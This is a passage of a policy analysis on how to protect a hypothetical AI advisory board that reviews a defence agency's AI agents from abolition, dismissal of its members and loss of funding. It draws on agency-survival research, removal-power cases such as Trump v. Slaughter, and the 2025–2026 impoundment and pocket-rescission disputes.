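Abolished functions sometimes return in another form. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the department's cybersecurity agency had set up a framework for working with companies on infrastructure security. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, one of the committees abolished 16 months earlier, had a similar role.

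### What predicts survival

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis (2002) tested whether legal form affects how long federal agencies last. He used the US government's official manual to identify 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared entirely or if its name, location and functions all changed, so a merger like the Pentagon's could count.

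He then estimated each agency's hazard rate, meaning its risk of termination in a given year if it has survived until then. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the sitting President and the President under whom the agency was created came from opposing parties. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, an analytical office that Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished after it had angered members of Congress with, among other things, unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices.

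To illustrate Lewis's ratios with an invented starting figure, suppose that the AI board exists by executive action and has a 5 per cent chance of termination each year. It then has an 81 per cent chance of lasting four years. Under an unfriendly President, the yearly risk rises to about 8.4 per cent and the four-year chance falls to 71 per cent. If a statute halves the original 5 per cent risk, the four-year chance is 90 per cent.

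A second article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004), used nearly the same data to estimate agency lifespans. The median agency lasted ten years. Statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely than others to survive for 15 years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive for 50. Agencies run by a board or commission lasted about half as long as similar agencies under a single head. Fixed terms for members and a limit on how many could belong to one party more than offset this difference, although the estimate for fixed terms was statistically weak and only 23 agencies had a party limit.

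These findings may not apply to purely advisory bodies, which Lewis left out of both studies. Congress may also write statutes mainly for agencies it already values, which might have lasted longer anyway. Lewis controlled for political conditions when each agency began, but this deals with only part of the problem. The advantage of a statute may still be larger for advisory bodies, because discretionary committees expire automatically and most agencies do not. The DHS terminations also suggest this.

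A separate budget line made no clear difference in either article. Lewis used the line as a sign of an agency's size, so the result is weak evidence about whether a budget line would protect a small board whose sponsor wants to stop funding it.

### Two years, five years, ten years or no end date

With a short term, somebody has to ask regularly whether the board is still worth its money. Opponents also get a regular chance to end it without giving a reason. The table is based on an assumed 90 per cent chance of success at each renewal and leaves out every other danger.

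| Term | Renewals needed to reach ten years | Chance of getting them all | Average wait until the next expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4 | 66% | 1 year |
| Five years | 1 | 90% | 2.5 years |
| Ten years | 0 | 100% | 5 years |
| Permanent | 0 | 100% | No expiry |

The last column matters most when the board is in a dispute with the agency. Under a two-year charter, an official who dislikes a study can expect to wait about a year before the board needs renewal. The board's twenty staff know this too. If a study of the strike-planning agent takes nine months, the renewal decision will be close enough for much of each charter period to affect how they write it up.

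A two-year charter suits a trial, or a board with one question to answer. An agency can set up such a board quickly and end it easily if the members add nothing. A charter this short is a poor choice for a board that will have to give the same officials bad news more than once.

A five-year charter would last longer than a presidential term, so some Presidents would never face the renewal decision. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), also found that the risk of termination for federal agencies peaks about five years after they start, which is about when the first renewal vote would fall. Whether advisory boards follow the same pattern is unknown, but a drafter has no reason to schedule the vote for the year when the only available estimate puts the risk highest.

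A ten-year charter always spans at least two presidential elections, so the officials who decide on renewal will probably not be the ones the board criticised in its early years. But the board's remit will become dated. A law written around today's AI agents may fit the systems of 2036 badly, and a board can spend years on questions that no longer matter. Congress can reduce this problem by describing the remit broadly and asking for a review of it every two or three years, without making the board's survival depend on each review.

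**Permanent establishment** removes the expiry date. Lewis objects that insulated agencies accumulate, so each President manages a government that responds less to elections. That objection is weaker against a board that can only advise. A more serious worry is that a permanent board could outlive its usefulness, and officials could keep citing its outside review in support of the agency's decisions long after the reviewers had stopped finding anything.

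A ten-year statutory charter looks like the best of these choices for a board meant to scrutinise a deploying agency. It takes the decision away from the agency and still requires Congress to reconsider the board.

### Sunset, extension and notice

A sunset clause ends a body on a fixed date unless Congress extends it. The weakness is that the board could close because of a crowded calendar or an unrelated dispute over the defence bill, without anyone having to vote for the closure or defend it.

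Under an automatic extension, the board continues for a limited period, say two years, if Congress has not decided its future by the end date. One extension is enough to survive a missed deadline, and unlimited extensions would make the board effectively permanent. The extension preserves the board's legal authority, but the board still needs an appropriation to pay its staff.

A duty to notify Congress before termination would fill the gap in the GSA rules. With 90 days' notice, the hypothetical board could finish a study, find another sponsor or persuade Congress to act. An agency could fairly complain about paying for three more months of advice it no longer wants, but that expense is modest if the board is in the middle of an inquiry.

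The duty has to cover inaction as well as action, because a clause limited to "termination" would not have applied to the expiry of JASON's contract or the DHS dismissals of January 2025.

Congress also cannot give one of its committees the power to block a closure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a law. A notice clause can make the agency wait and explain its decision, but Congress still has to pass a law to stop the closure.

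### Sample clauses

In paraphrase, the founding law could provide as follows.

1. **Establishment.** This Act itself establishes the board. The Secretary may not abolish, suspend or merge it, and no general power over advisory committees allows the Secretary to do so.
2. **Duration.** The board lasts for ten years from the day that a majority of its first members take office. This period replaces the two-year limit in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. (Starting the clock then means that slow appointments do not use up the term.)
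3. **Charter.** The board's chair files any charter that the law requires. If a filing is late, the board keeps working.
4. **Review.** During the eighth year, the Government Accountability Office reports to Congress on whether the board has examined the right systems, whether agencies have used its advice, and whether another body could now do the work.
5. **Extension.** If Congress has neither renewed nor ended the board by the end of the ten years, the board continues once, for two more years.
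6. **Notice.** An official who plans to withdraw the board's staff or offices, let a supporting contract lapse, or remove enough members to stop its work must tell the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees in writing 90 days beforehand. The letter gives the reasons and lists every unfinished study. Support and access continue during the 90 days.
7. **Winding up.** If the board does end, its members have 60 days to complete a final report from the evidence they already hold. The board's records, including unfinished drafts, go to the same congressional committees under the usual protections for classified material.

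If Congress will not create a board, a drafter can ask for only the notice and winding-up clauses and apply them to a committee that the agency charters for itself. The notice clause would then need to cover abolition, merger and a decision not to renew the charter, and the letter would be due 90 days before the charter expires.

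## Choosing who appoints and removes the members

A board with a ten-year charter and a full budget still cannot act without enough members. Suppose that five of the hypothetical AI board's nine members make a quorum, the smallest number who must be in office or present for it to act. If the President dismisses five, the remaining four cannot approve a report. The board keeps its money and staff, but the staff cannot publish anything in its name.

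### Dismissals by the Pentagon and the President

When the Pentagon dismissed the members of its advisory boards in April 2025, it spared boards whose members the President or Congress had appointed. The January dismissals at Homeland Security had shown that a founding statute gives members little protection if the department chooses them. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

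Presidential appointment protects a member from the Secretary but not from the President. In 2026 the Trump administration fired the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation and advises the President and Congress on science. Congress created that board by statute, and the President appoints its members to six-year terms.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Slaughter* and *Cook*

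Congress has often tried to protect the members of independent boards with for-cause clauses, which let the President remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Without such a clause, members usually serve at will, meaning the President can dismiss them for any reason or none. For-cause clauses lost most of their force when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

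In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Chief Justice John Roberts started with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. He reasoned that the President needs subordinates to help carry out the laws and, because he is answerable for what they do, must be able to remove those he no longer trusts. Roberts found support in the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster.

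In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court upheld the same for-cause clause because it saw the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. But Roberts held that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, because it writes rules with the force of law, enforces them in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. The majority overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the principle that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule of presidential removal.

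Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted "chaos" for the lower courts as they work out which other officials the ruling covers.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' for-cause protection by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office. The justices reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept out of political control. A governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer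 them, and Cook could stay in office while she fought her removal. The lower courts must decide whether the allegations justified removing her.

The Research Service describes *Cook* as the only exception so far to the general rule for high-level executive officers. It suggests that when other officials claim protection from removal, courts may look for precedents from the country's first decades. An AI advisory board has no obvious precedent from that period.

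The majority in *Slaughter* also left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who answer to a department head or another senior official. For an advisory board, the most important open question is how far executive power extends, which the Court declined to define.

### Whether the ruling covers a board that only advises

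The hypothetical AI board would only advise, so it would do none of the three things that made the FTC executive. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". In another passage, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, the majority accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) on powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate.

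Gregory Katsas, a conservative appeals judge, had raised a similar possibility six months earlier. In a ruling for Trump on two other agencies, he wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* might now cover only bodies with "purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). He was speculating, but the Supreme Court has since narrowed the precedent to something close to what he described.

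The government has a good reply, because Roberts added that Congress may not "foist" its assistants on the President. A board inside the executive branch that tells the Secretary which AI agents to field is arguably helping the President run the armed forces rather than helping Congress write laws. Roberts also wrote that everyone within the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, and he made no exception for officials who only write reports. The President's authority over the military is also unusually strong.

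The board's claim to protection therefore depends largely on whom it serves. A legislative-branch body that investigates for Congress has a strong claim. An executive-branch board that reports mainly to the deploying agency has a weaker one, and any decision-making power weakens it further. For example, if a command needed the board's approval to field the strike-planning agent, the board would be helping to run a weapons programme. The lower courts are still working out the limits. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that on 17 November a federal appeals panel in Washington was considering removals at two obscure government boards.

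A drafter who chooses an executive-branch board should still include a for-cause removal clause, because courts may uphold it. The clause poses little risk to the rest of the law. When the Supreme Court has struck down such clauses, it has usually left the rest of the law in force, so the board would continue with members who serve at will.

The 90-day notice clause in the previous section has a similar weakness. If it applied to the President, it would keep members he wants to dismiss in office during the waiting period, and a court could treat it as a limit on removal. A duty to send Congress the reasons on the day of the dismissal is easier to defend, though it would not prevent the dismissal.

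### The privacy board case

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board closely resembles the kind of body discussed here. It is a panel of experts that analyses the executive branch's counterterrorism work and advises the President and Congress. The President nominates its five members, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms.

On 21 January 2025 the White House personnel office emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and the administration fired them. Trump had nominated both men in 2018, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* in the litigation database Clearinghouse. A third Democrat, the board's chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, left at about the same time.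 Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) counts her among those fired, while The Record describes her departure as already planned.

The board had one member left, a Republican. It could not open or close any project, but its staff could continue work the members had already approved. LeBlanc and Felten sued in February, arguing that the firings were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treats privacy.

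The board's statute has no for-cause clause. The omission was once common for bodies that everyone treated as independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the Securities and Exchange Commission has no formal removal protection either, and that in practice this had hardly mattered before. The fired members had to persuade the courts that Congress had implied a protection. They pointed out that Congress had given members fixed, staggered terms and deleted a phrase under which they served at the President's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The Justice Department thought it implausible that Congress had created a removal restriction when it rewrote the statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

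On 21 May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for two removed members in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He described the board as independent and nonpartisan and held that its design implied that members could not be removed without cause. He ordered the board to treat both men as though they had never left.

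On 1 July, less than six weeks after Walton's order, a D.C. Circuit panel suspended it in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges found nothing in the statute that restricts removal. They said that courts had implied such a restriction only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the privacy board analyses and advises. An advisory role may help a board defend a for-cause clause, but it counted against these members because their statute had no such clause. The loss of the quorum did not persuade the panel to leave the order in place, because the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments in an earlier case and still kept dismissed officials out of office.

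In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case was apparently still pending on 13 November 2026, when the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). Even a victory for the fired members would now return only LeBlanc, whose term runs until January 2028, because Felten's term had already expired and the law let him stay on only until 29 January 2026.

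## Securing the money

The hypothetical AI board would spend most of its $1 million a month on people. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), probably the most similar government agency, pay and benefits take about 70 per cent of the budget, according to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). Such a body has few purchases to postpone when money runs short, so it loses staff, and their replacements need security clearances before they can read a test record. An official could therefore silence the board by cutting its payroll, without changing its charter or members.

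### Five ways to pay for the board

| Route | Who can cut it | How quickly | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study fees from client agencies | Each client | At the next order | The board and the client |
| Share of the sponsor's general account | The sponsor's budget office | Within weeks | Hardly anyone outside the sponsor |
| Line item in the sponsor's budget | Congress, often after the sponsor leaves it out of a request | Usually at the next annual bill | Congress, and the public if the line is unclassified |
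| Separate appropriation to the board | Congress, often after the White House asks for less | Usually at the next annual bill | Congress and the public |
| Money outside annual appropriations | Congress, by changing the law, or whoever has to request the money | Months or years for Congress, one quarter for the requester | Everyone, if Congress does it |

Study fees work better as a supplement than as the board's main income. At $500,000 a study, the board would have to sell 24 studies a year to raise $12 million, and the JASON programme produced only 10 to 15 a year. A board that needs two sales a month will be tempted by quick, agreeable questions, and a client that dislikes a report can stop ordering studies without giving a reason. Fees are still useful because they prevent any single agency from controlling the whole budget, and a second paying customer kept JASON alive in 2019.

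Funding the board from a share of the sponsor's general account is the weakest arrangement. The budget office can cut that share midyear with an internal memo, and Congress will see no change in the account's total.

The sponsor can omit a line item from its next budget request, but Congress can put it back, and both steps leave a record. If the line item is in the classified part of the intelligence budget, only people with clearances will see that record.

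With a separate appropriation, Congress gives the money directly to the board. DNFSB gets its money this way, so the Energy Department, whose nuclear weapons plants it inspects, never holds it. Congress can still appropriate less than the White House requests. For fiscal year 2026, it gave DNFSB $42 million instead of the requested $45 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). But a cut like that is public, so the board's supporters can argue about it.

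An independent body also has overheads of its own. DNFSB's lease was due to end in March 2026, and the government's property agency had estimated that relocating would cost $25.8 million, more than half DNFSB's annual budget. DNFSB uses a service centre at the Interior Department for payroll and accounting. An AI board should likewise buy these services from a department that it doesn't advise.

The fifth route is a permanent law that funds the board every year without a new vote. To stop the money, Congress would have to pass another law, which is harder than leaving a line out of a bill. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, has this kind of funding, and it has had a difficult two years.

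A separate appropriation is probably the best arrangement a drafter can realistically get for a board that reviews a deploying agency's systems, and a tightly worded line item is the second best.

### What makes a line item binding

The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) notes that Congress can steer an agency through line items, the text of a bill or the accompanying committee report. Only the enacted text has legal force, so an agency can legally ignore a table in a committee report, though it risks facing an angry committee at the next budget.

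In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children in the Southwest. The Service had funded the programme from its general appropriation, then ended it in 1985 and moved the resources to a national effort. The families who sued lost because no statute had set the money aside for those children. A board funded by a share of its sponsor's general account would be in the same position.

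Congress can make a funding table legally binding by stating in the act that the agency must allocate the money as the table shows. A drafter who cannot get a separate funding line for the advisory body into the act should ask for this requirement instead.

The board's funding line also needs protection from the department's powers to move money. An agency needs statutory authority to transfer money from one appropriation account to another. Defence appropriations acts provide it each year, letting the Secretary transfer several billion dollars for higher-priority military needs if the White House budget office approves. Reprogramming, which shifts money between purposes within one account, generally needs no statute, although the appropriations committees expect notice of large changes. The drafter can block both by stating that no other law permits anyone to transfer or reprogram the board's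 money. A clause that made such moves depend on a committee's consent would conflict with *Chadha*, the legislative veto case.

The words around the sum matter as much as the sum:

- "Not to exceed $12,000,000" sets a ceiling, and the department may spend nothing. DNFSB's proposed appropriation allows it "not to exceed $1,000" for official receptions, which plainly does not oblige it to hold any.
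- "Not less than $12,000,000" sets a floor. The department may spend more on the board but not less.
- "$12,000,000, which shall be available only for the board" sets both, so the department can neither starve the board nor top it up from the same account.

A funding floor has a loophole if the sponsor's officials sign the contracts, because they could hold the money until September and then spend all of it on a database the board never asked for. The law should give the board's chair the power to commit the funds and require the department to release them in equal quarterly amounts.

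The final choice is how long the money stays available. An agency must commit one-year money by 30 September, the end of the federal fiscal year. After that date it can use the money to pay bills on existing commitments but not to make new ones. The $45 million proposed for DNFSB for fiscal year 2027 would be multi-year money, available until 30 September 2028. The consumer bureau can keep its money until it has spent it.

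A new board can build a reserve from two-year money without asking for extra. If its spending rises steadily from nothing to $1 million a month over its first six months, as staff arrive, it will spend $3 million instead of $6 million and end the year with $3 million left. It can then carry the reserve forward every year by spending its oldest money first. With one-year money, it would lose the $3 million on 30 September.

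If the board works through a contractor, one-year money can pay for work into the next fiscal year. The law generally lets an agency sign a service contract of up to 12 months that crosses fiscal years and pay for all of it with the current year's money. JASON's current management order crosses the fiscal year in this way.

### Telling Congress what the board needs

Most agencies must send their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, rather than directly to Congress. The office decides the figure that goes into the President's budget, and officials must then defend that figure in public, even if they asked for a different amount. A board inside the Pentagon would first have to get its request past the department's own budget staff.

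Congress has made exceptions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board must send Congress a copy of their budget requests when they submit them to the White House. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, may tell Congress if the President's figure would substantially inhibit their work. Direct submission lets appropriators see who made a cut, although it does not itself provide money. If the AI board asked for $12 million and the President's budget contained $6 million, Congress would know that the board had not proposed the reduction.

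DNFSB has a weaker version. A 2017 provision reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* gives the board ten days after the President's budget to send the armed services and appropriations committees "a letter certifying that the requested budget is sufficient" for its mission that year.

The statute's wording assumes that the budget request is sufficient. A board that thinks the request too small can only withhold the certification letter or write one that the statute doesn't describe. The first round looks like a formality, since DNFSB sent its certification on 12 February 2018, the day the President's budget came out (Hamilton, 2018, *2019 Budget Certification Letter to House Committee on Appropriations*). Whoever signs such a letter also serves under the President whose budget it certifies. DNFSB's 2027 budget document listed one member and four vacancies, so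 that burden could fall on one person.

The letter still has some use because it gives the committees a figure that the board has publicly called adequate. If they appropriate less, they can be asked why. A better clause for the AI board would have the chair report *whether* the request is enough, how much the board asked for, and which reviews it would drop at the President's figure. The chair should send a second letter after Congress passes the appropriation, when the real number is known.

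### How a President can hold money back

The board can spend its appropriation only after the White House budget office apportions it, which means releasing the money in instalments, usually by quarter. An agency that spends more than the office has released breaks the law.

Impoundment is an executive delay or refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon had refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. Under the Act, a President has two lawful options, deferral and rescission. The President can defer spending within the fiscal year for reasons such as keeping an emergency reserve or doing the work more efficiently, but not because he or she disagrees with the programme. For a rescission, the President asks Congress to cancel the money permanently. The President may withhold the money for 45 days while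 Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress has not agreed by then. Only days of continuous session count, so a long adjournment can extend the period.

Congress sometimes agrees to cancel funding when a President asks, as it did in July 2025, when it cancelled about $9 billion at President Trump's request. That included $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasting for the following two years. Rescission bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Funding the board several years ahead would therefore not protect it if Congress and the President were both hostile to it and worked together.

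In a pocket rescission, the President sends the rescission request so late in the fiscal year that the funds expire before anyone can use them, as *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains. GAO considers the practice unlawful.

Slow release draws less attention because it can happen without a message to Congress. Suppose the budget office lets the AI board have $500,000 a month instead of $1 million. After nine months the board has received $4.5 million and has probably lost half its staff. The remaining $7.5 million arrives with three months to go, too late to hire cleared analysts, and any money the board has not committed by late September could be lost to a pocket rescission. Officials can also blame a delay on a contract negotiation or a security review. Real delays of that kind are lawful, and outsiders can't easily tell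 them from invented ones.

In February 2025 Trump ordered the budget office to adjust independent regulatory agencies' apportionments, the instalments in which they receive their money, to suit his priorities where the law allows. The order doesn't cover an advisory board, which isn't a regulator, but the budget office already apportions most executive agencies' money. Congress had required the office to publish its apportionments, which is the best way to spot delayed funding early. The office took down the website that published them in March 2025 and restored it that August after losing in court. The AI board's founding law could require the chair to notify GAO and the appropriations committees if an instalment is more than 15 days late or smaller than a quarter of the year's money.

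### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 GAO found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, libraries and museums, the Head Start preschool programme and medical research. The libraries case is closest to an advisory board's situation, because it involved a small agency with its own founding statute that the President had ordered to shrink to the legal minimum. GAO's findings do not bind the executive branch. GAO can sue under the Impoundment Control Act to release money, as it did in 1975, but a body with a monthly payroll may run out of money before the lawsuit ends.

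At the end of August 2025, Trump moved to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid through the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. Humanitarian groups had sued over the withholding, and a federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding it while the case continued. The President's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in the decision, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026).

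A year later Trump did the same with domestic money. On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until after the November election, he proposed cancelling funds in 11 accounts. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) put the total at $810 million, for health, education and other programmes. The 45 days could not have ended before 9 November, almost six weeks after the money was due to expire.

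GAO's lawyers replied within four days. Their letter to congressional leaders, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), concluded that the Act allows only a temporary hold. The law requires the President to make the funds available unless Congress rescinds them, and he cannot do that once they have expired. The administration argues that it may withhold money for the full 45 days even if the money expires in that time. Its best textual argument is that the Act sets no deadline for sending a request. GAO has the better argument, because the administration's reading would let a President cancel any unspent one-year money every September without a vote in Congress, which would leave the Act with no purpose.

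Who may take such a dispute to court is less clear. In the foreign aid case, the administration argued that private groups cannot sue because the Act leaves these arguments to the President and Congress. In *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, says the Supreme Court seemed preliminarily open to that argument. The Center objects that the Act expressly does not affect the claims of parties to impoundment lawsuits. It adds that a President can hardly claim to be in dialogue with Congress when Congress is not in session.

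By early October 2026, a challenge to the second pocket rescission was in court, and no court had upheld the practice on its merits. As of early December, neither case had a known final ruling. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told Freking that he expected the courts to make the final decision. Democrats were trying to tighten the next appropriations bills, and the Center wants Congress to restore the lost money before the end of the year.

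A drafter should assume for now that a President can withhold money through a pocket rescission, at least for long enough to close a small body. The foreign aid order is especially worrying for a defence board because the government would surely argue that military advice deserves the same deference as foreign policy. Someone also has to be able to sue. A board inside the executive branch would normally depend on the Justice Department, which would be defending the President. A university or company that employs the staff under contract has a better chance, and it should file before 30 September, because courts can generally preserve money only if the suit began before the money expired.

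A board that spends steadily would lose little, because on 25 September it would have only about $165,000 of its $12 million left. The $3 million reserve is at greater risk, since a pocket rescission can take all of it if the money is in its last year. If the money has another year to run, the President has to release it after the 45 days and the board can still use it. The board therefore has a strong reason to spend its oldest money first.

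### How Congress closed its own adviser

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment without the President's involvement. It had created the office in 1972 to give its committees technical advice, and had put a board of six senators and six representatives in charge, split evenly between the parties. By the 1990s the office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself.

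Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to make government smaller, and they wanted to start with Congress. The office's critics complained that its studies took too long and overlapped with the work of other congressional agencies. Some also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Its defenders in both parties failed to save it. The legislative appropriation for 1996 gave the office only enough money to wind up its work, and it shut at the end of September 1995.

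Within nine months of taking over Congress, a new majority closed the 23-year-old office by changing one line in an annual spending bill, without having to repeal its founding law. Having its own line made the office easy to single out, and its $22 million budget was small enough that few members would fight over it but large enough to make cutting it symbolic.

A later Congress can undo what an earlier one did, however carefully it was drafted, so supporters can only make that politically harder. The office served congressional committees, so no executive department would have missed it, and the public barely knew of it. An AI board whose reports had visibly changed how a command fields its strike-planning agent would have more people ready to defend its $12 million.

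### The consumer bureau's protected money

A drafter worried that an annual line is easy to cut may prefer to avoid annual bills altogether. Congress tried this in 2010 with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" and requests it from the Federal Reserve, which must transfer it up to a legal cap. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) describes the arrangement as a deliberate choice to keep the bureau outside the annual process. The appropriations committees cannot review the transfers, and the White House budget office cannot apportion them.

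In May 2024 the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement is a valid appropriation under the Constitution. A similar law for an AI board should therefore be constitutional if it names the source of the money and its purpose.

Nine months later, the threat to the bureau's funding came from its own leadership. In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting head. Vought declined to request any more money that fiscal year, calling the bureau's reserves "excessive". His predecessor had already requested $494 million for the first half of the year, so the bureau could operate on its reserves for a while. By the end of September it had $115 million left for general expenses.

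In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, gave Vought a reason to keep refusing. By law, the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The office read "earnings" as profits, and the Federal Reserve's interest costs had exceeded its income since 2022. Under that reading the bureau had nothing to request, and it told a court that it would run out of money early in 2026.

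In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the theory on 30 December. She noted that the Federal Reserve had kept paying the bureau throughout its own loss-making years. She wrote that any shortfall would be "the intended result of the defendants' own actions" and would breach her earlier order to keep the bureau working. Vought then requested the money, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

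Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026), a post on a law-firm blog, argues that her reading, which treats all revenue as earnings, creates a needless constitutional problem about Congress's control of public money. But judges have sided with her so far, including one in a case that Goodwin covered in March. In September a judge in Oregon became the third to find the funding halt unlawful, as Berry (2026) reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*. By then the administration had suspended the policy, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

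Congress did more lasting damage in July 2025, when it lowered the bureau's funding cap for that year from $823 million to $446 million, a cut of 46 per cent. The House version would have set the cap at $249 million, limited the bureau's reserve to $12 million and sent the rest of its savings to the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The administration has also tried to cut the staff directly, but a June court order stopped it from immediately dismissing about two-thirds of them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

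The bureau is still open, so the unusual funding has not failed. Its savings carried it through a year when its own director wanted no money for it. But the law relied on the director being willing to request money, and it described the source in a word that lawyers could dispute for months. The law governing an AI board should make the Treasury transfer a stated sum, adjusted for pay rises, on 1 October each year without waiting for a request. It should avoid disputable terms like "earnings" or "available surplus".

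Funding the board through a small percentage of the department's spending on AI contracts would create a poor incentive. The board's income would grow whenever the agency deployed more AI, yet the board may have to advise against deployment.

Members of the appropriations committees will probably resist any permanent funding. They have a reasonable case, because annual bills give elected officials a regular chance to ask whether an agency still deserves its money. If Congress later imposed a cut like the bureau's, the AI board's funding would drop from $12 million to about $6.5 million.

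### The $12 million board in a bad year

A drafter has to plan for years like this one. Congress has not finished the regular appropriations bills for fiscal year 2027, and a temporary law keeps agencies running until 11 December 2026. If Congress misses that date, some agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

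The table compares two versions of the board at the start of a fiscal year. Both spend $1 million a month. One has only one-year money, and the other has carried over $3 million.

| What happens on 1 October | One-year money only | With $3 million carried over |
|---|---|---|
| The President withholds the new appropriation | Stops at once | Runs until the end of December |
| Congress passes a continuing resolution at last year's rate | Carries on | Carries on |
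| Congress passes nothing and the government shuts down | Stops at once | Runs until the end of December |

In the first case, the President withholds the appropriation. The old year's money expires on 30 September, and the next day the President asks Congress to cancel the new $12 million. The board with no savings has to send its staff home. The board that carried over $3 million spends about half of it during the 45 days the President can legally withhold the new money, a period that ends in mid-November. If the budget office still refuses to release the money, that board has six more weeks to find help. However, the President could include the carried-over $3 million in the same request, in which case both boards would stop work.

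A continuing resolution is milder, at least for a board that already exists. It is a temporary law that lets agencies spend at the previous year's rate until Congress finishes the regular bills. For the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December 2026, a board with a $12 million budget could spend about $2.4 million. It could not use any increase Congress was planning.

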